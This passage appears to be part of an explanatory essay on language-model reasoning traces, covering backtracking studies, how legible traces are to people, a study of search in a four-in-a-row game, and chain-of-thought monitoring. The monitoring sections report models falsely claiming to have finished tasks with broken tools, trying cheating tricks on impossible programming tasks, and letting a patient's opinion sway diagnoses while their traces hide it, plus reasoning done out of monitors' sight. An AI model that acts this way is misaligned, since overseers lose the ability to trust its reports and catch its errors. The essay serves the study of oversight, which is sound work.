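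At first the model gave the four options similar probabilities, and then one option began to lead. Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, another answer later did the same, and the second was the final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, it first favored "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of the backtracking cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

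Accuracy was 34% higher with backtracking than without. This is probably a relative difference. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals, so a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy without backtracking at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The association between reversals and accuracy doesn't establish the study's conclusion that revising answers makes the model more accurate, because Cui and Ye didn't make the model backtrack or prevent it from doing so. Reversals may be more common on questions where the model has the relevant knowledge but one wrong option is plausible. That knowledge would then explain the higher accuracy, and the reversals would only be a sign of it. The breakdown of abandoned answers covers only wrong options, so it doesn't show how often the model abandoned a correct one.

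Cui and Ye varied the difficulty of the questions and found causal evidence that the amount of unwritten exploration depends on the answer options. With the same question and correct answer, the early period in which the model's probabilities changed was 54% longer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The abstract says that easier options shortened this period by 54%, but the increase reported in the text implies a reduction of about 35%.)

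Researchers could test whether backtracking itself helps by running the same questions with and without altering the model's internal state to keep the first leading answer in front. If this alteration lowered accuracy, and a similar one that let the model switch answers did not, the reversals would account for at least part of the gain. Stopping the passes just before a reversal would be easier, but it would also remove any other useful work done in the later passes.

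## Whether people can follow and trust a written search

People can read a search that a model writes out, but they can't read how a model like Huginn-0125 revises its answer internally. A written search may still be hard to follow, or it may be easy to follow but leave out whatever determined the answer. Some readers only want to check the result, so they have no use for the failed attempts.

### Reading a long trace

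A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words per minute. Much of it may be repetition. In the robe problem described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 reaches the same total four times. Someone who followed the first calculation learns little from the other three, but has to read each one to see whether it corrects the one before.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and backtracking as obstacles to reading. Its simplest score is 1 divided by the number of tokens, so a trace of 500 tokens scores four times as high as one of 2,000. On this score alone, a very short trace would do well even if it explained almost nothing. A second test can expose such traces. A weaker model tries to continue a trace from its first part, and its success rate indicates how much the text helps a less capable reader.

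That reader is still a model. The paper supports its claim that wordy text is harder on people by citing research from 1999 to 2019. That research predates reasoning models, so it is only indirect evidence about people who read traces.

Legibility also depends on the reader. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, points out that an accurate explanation in French is useless to a reader who doesn't know French. Similarly, a proof that skips routine algebra may be clear to a mathematician but not to a student.

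### Three versions of one solution

The eight-step trace in the section on measurement made 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 after abandoning two attempts. A reader could receive that work in any of these forms:

| Version | Text | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | All eight steps | Nothing that the model wrote, but four of the steps lead nowhere |
| Summary | Tried 10 − 4 with one continuation, then found a solution from 9 + 10 and checked it | The calculations, and the attempt with 19 + 13 |
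| Clean solution | 9 + 10 = 19, 19 − 13 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24 | Every sign that the model tried anything else |

The clean solution is best for checking the answer, because the reader only has to repeat three calculations and confirm that each number appears once. The failed attempts don't make the answer any more certain, since (9 + 10 − 13) × 4 equals 24 however the model found it.

Readers need to see failed attempts when a model's conclusion depends on ruling out the alternatives. For example, it is true that no solution starts with 4 + 9, but no single calculation can show this. To check it, the reader needs a list of all 48 paths from that move or a program that runs through them. Likewise, to check that a recommended delivery route is the cheapest of six, the reader needs the costs of the other five.

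A summary takes less time to read than the full trace, but the reader has to trust whoever wrote it. If the summary described 10 − 4 as a move that "didn't work", the reader would need the full trace to learn that the model had dropped this promising move after trying one continuation.

### What decided the move in four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen and colleagues tested whether the search in a trace determines what the model then does. They used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a 4 × 9 grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. They chose it partly because models have probably seen much less of it in training than of chess.

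The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models, counting different effort levels as separate models, with four games for every pair. Thirteen returned only summaries without the intermediate steps, so the analysis used the other 14, which produced 9,696 full traces. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered. A person also mapped 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's trees matched 75% of these maps exactly, and the typical mismatch was a single move.

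Models with larger search trees won more often. Breadth, the number of next moves a model considered, predicted winning. Depth, the number of moves it looked ahead, made no measurable difference once the researchers had accounted for breadth. The comparison covers only 14 models, and those that search broadly may be stronger for other reasons. Testing the same model at two effort levels is a more controlled comparison. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more at high effort than at medium, which suggests that extra reasoning helps but doesn't show whether breadth or depth was responsible.

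The models' deepest lookahead averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, compared with 4 to 6 for people in earlier research. The figures for people come from a statistical model of their play, not from written reasoning, so the comparison is rough.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the rule that best predicted which move a model would choose from its own tree. They scored each position by features such as three pieces in a row. One rule gives a move the value

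(1 − γ) × h + γ × r,

where h is the score of the position right after the move, r is the value after the opponent's best reply, and γ is the weight on looking ahead. Suppose move A has h = 5 and r = 1, and move B has h = 3 and r = 2. A short-sighted player, with γ = 0, picks A. A player who relies entirely on lookahead, with γ = 1, picks B.

The best-fitting γ was close to zero for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-lookahead rule 512 times. Earlier research on people had found the opposite. With a different way of scoring positions, γ was zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so some models may make limited use of lookahead.

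This shows which rule fits the choices, but not whether the written reasoning caused them. To find out, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the traces from three models and had each model choose again immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final choice. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. The table shows how often each model's move changed when Chen and colleagues also deleted part of a branch.

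| Also missing from the trace | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The branch, except paragraphs about the model's own next move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the opponent's replies put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The branch exploring the chosen move clearly influenced the choice, but its deeper parts hardly did. Even with the whole branch removed, the models chose the same move 40% to 68% of the time, so they often didn't need the written argument to reach it.

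A weakness of the deletion test is that a paragraph calling a move strong may mention only that move, even if the verdict came from looking several moves ahead. Putting the paragraph back would then also restore the result of the deeper search. But the fitted rules, which don't depend on these paragraphs, also suggest that the models mostly ignored deeper positions.

Deleting the largest unchosen branch made almost no difference, whereas Feng and colleagues found that deleting abandoned branches raised accuracy. One possible reason is that their models kept reasoning after the deletion, while the models here had to choose a move immediately. Feng and colleagues also used only traces that had ended in wrong answers.

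Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the short-sighted choices. Models may be bad at carrying a value from a deep position back to the first move, especially across a long text. They may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring lookahead could be sensible if models often mispredict positions several moves ahead. The researchers add that models are under little pressure to stop writing lookahead that they don't use.

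All of this comes from a single game. Deep steps may matter more in a calculation, where a later step often uses the result of an earlier one directly.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how important each reasoning step was and tested whether the text alone revealed which steps mattered. The text revealed this reasonably well in incorrect responses but hardly at all in correct ones. A trace may therefore be more useful for finding where an answer went wrong than for explaining why it came out right.

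### Trace length and what a monitor can detect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This includes catching ordinary mistakes.

Guan and colleagues measured it by having one model, the monitor, read another model's trace and answer a question about what that model did. In one test, a model diagnosed patients with and without the patient's own opinion in the prompt. If the opinion changed its answers, the monitor had to detect the influence. In another, the model solved physics problems that only a few known principles can solve, and the monitor had to find one of them in the trace. For most tests, the score was roughly

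share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared.

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Scores generally rose as traces got longer. Monitors that saw only the trace did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Guan and colleagues suggest using a smaller model at high effort in place of a larger one at low effort. The two can be about equally capable, and the smaller model's longer traces are easier to monitor, although it takes more total computation. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing its new reasoning to the monitor also helped.

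These results don't justify keeping repetition. The researchers varied trace length through the effort setting, so the longer traces probably contained more reasoning as well as more repeated text. A better test would delete only the duplicate passages and measure whether the monitor's score fell. It would also need human readers, since a model can read 20,000 tokens far faster than a person.

A trace is less informative when the task needs little reasoning. In some of Guan and colleagues' tests, the tools a model needed were broken, but it could still claim to have finished the job. Some traces gave no sign of the false claim, probably because the model didn't have to work anything out to make it.

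### What GPT-6 Astra no longer writes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they are shorter. More of them are empty or nearly empty, and the short traces often leave out evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests.

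It remained on two others, including the test with the patient's opinion. That opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but the reasons in its traces looked unrelated to the opinion. A longer trace doesn't help if it leaves out the real influence. The opinion appeared more often in Astra's final answers than in Sol's, so it is worth reading both the trace and the answer.

Failed attempts sometimes misled the monitor. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, it flagged some of Sol's traces as suspicious because they contained tricks that the model had tried and then undone, even though the model had not cheated in the end. Such attempts can be ignored when checking the finished program, but they are useful for studying what the model tends to try.

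According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often. A likely cause is that the model can do more without writing. AISI measured this ability for its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by giving models mathematics problems to solve without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

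The exact figure is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate of about 19 minutes in one version. Astra had reached the top of the scale on ten sets of shorter tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all.

The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

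Shortening a trace can therefore help or harm the reader, depending on what is removed. If a program removes three repeated calculations from a saved trace, the reader saves time and can still consult the original. But readers can't inspect reasoning that the model never wrote down. A training reward based only on correctness and length gives the model the same credit for dropping a fourth calculation of the same total as for dropping an equally long sentence about the patient's opinion.

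Training can also make traces easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, one of them because of compression, and monitorability improved in all three.

### What a useful record keeps

It makes sense to keep both a short record for everyday reading and the full trace for when something goes wrong. The short record should list the steps that the answer depends on, without repeating any, along with any assumptions. It should also say which serious alternatives the model considered, how far it tested them and why it dropped them. If the model checked its answer five times in the same way, one line about the check is enough. For the number puzzle, most readers need only the clean solution.

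A medical question needs a fuller record. If a doctor asks why a patient is anemic, a useful record might list iron deficiency as the most likely cause because the patient's iron stores are low, and vitamin B12 deficiency as unlikely because the B12 level is normal. It would also show that the reason for the low iron is still unknown, that the patient has not been tested for slow bleeding, and that the patient had suggested iron deficiency. The doctor can check each of these statements against the patient's file in a minute or two.

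The trace can't prove that the patient's suggestion had no effect on the diagnosis. The doctor can test for an effect by running the same case several times with the suggestion and several times without it. If the diagnosis differs consistently between the two sets of runs, the suggestion influenced the model, even if the trace never mentions it.
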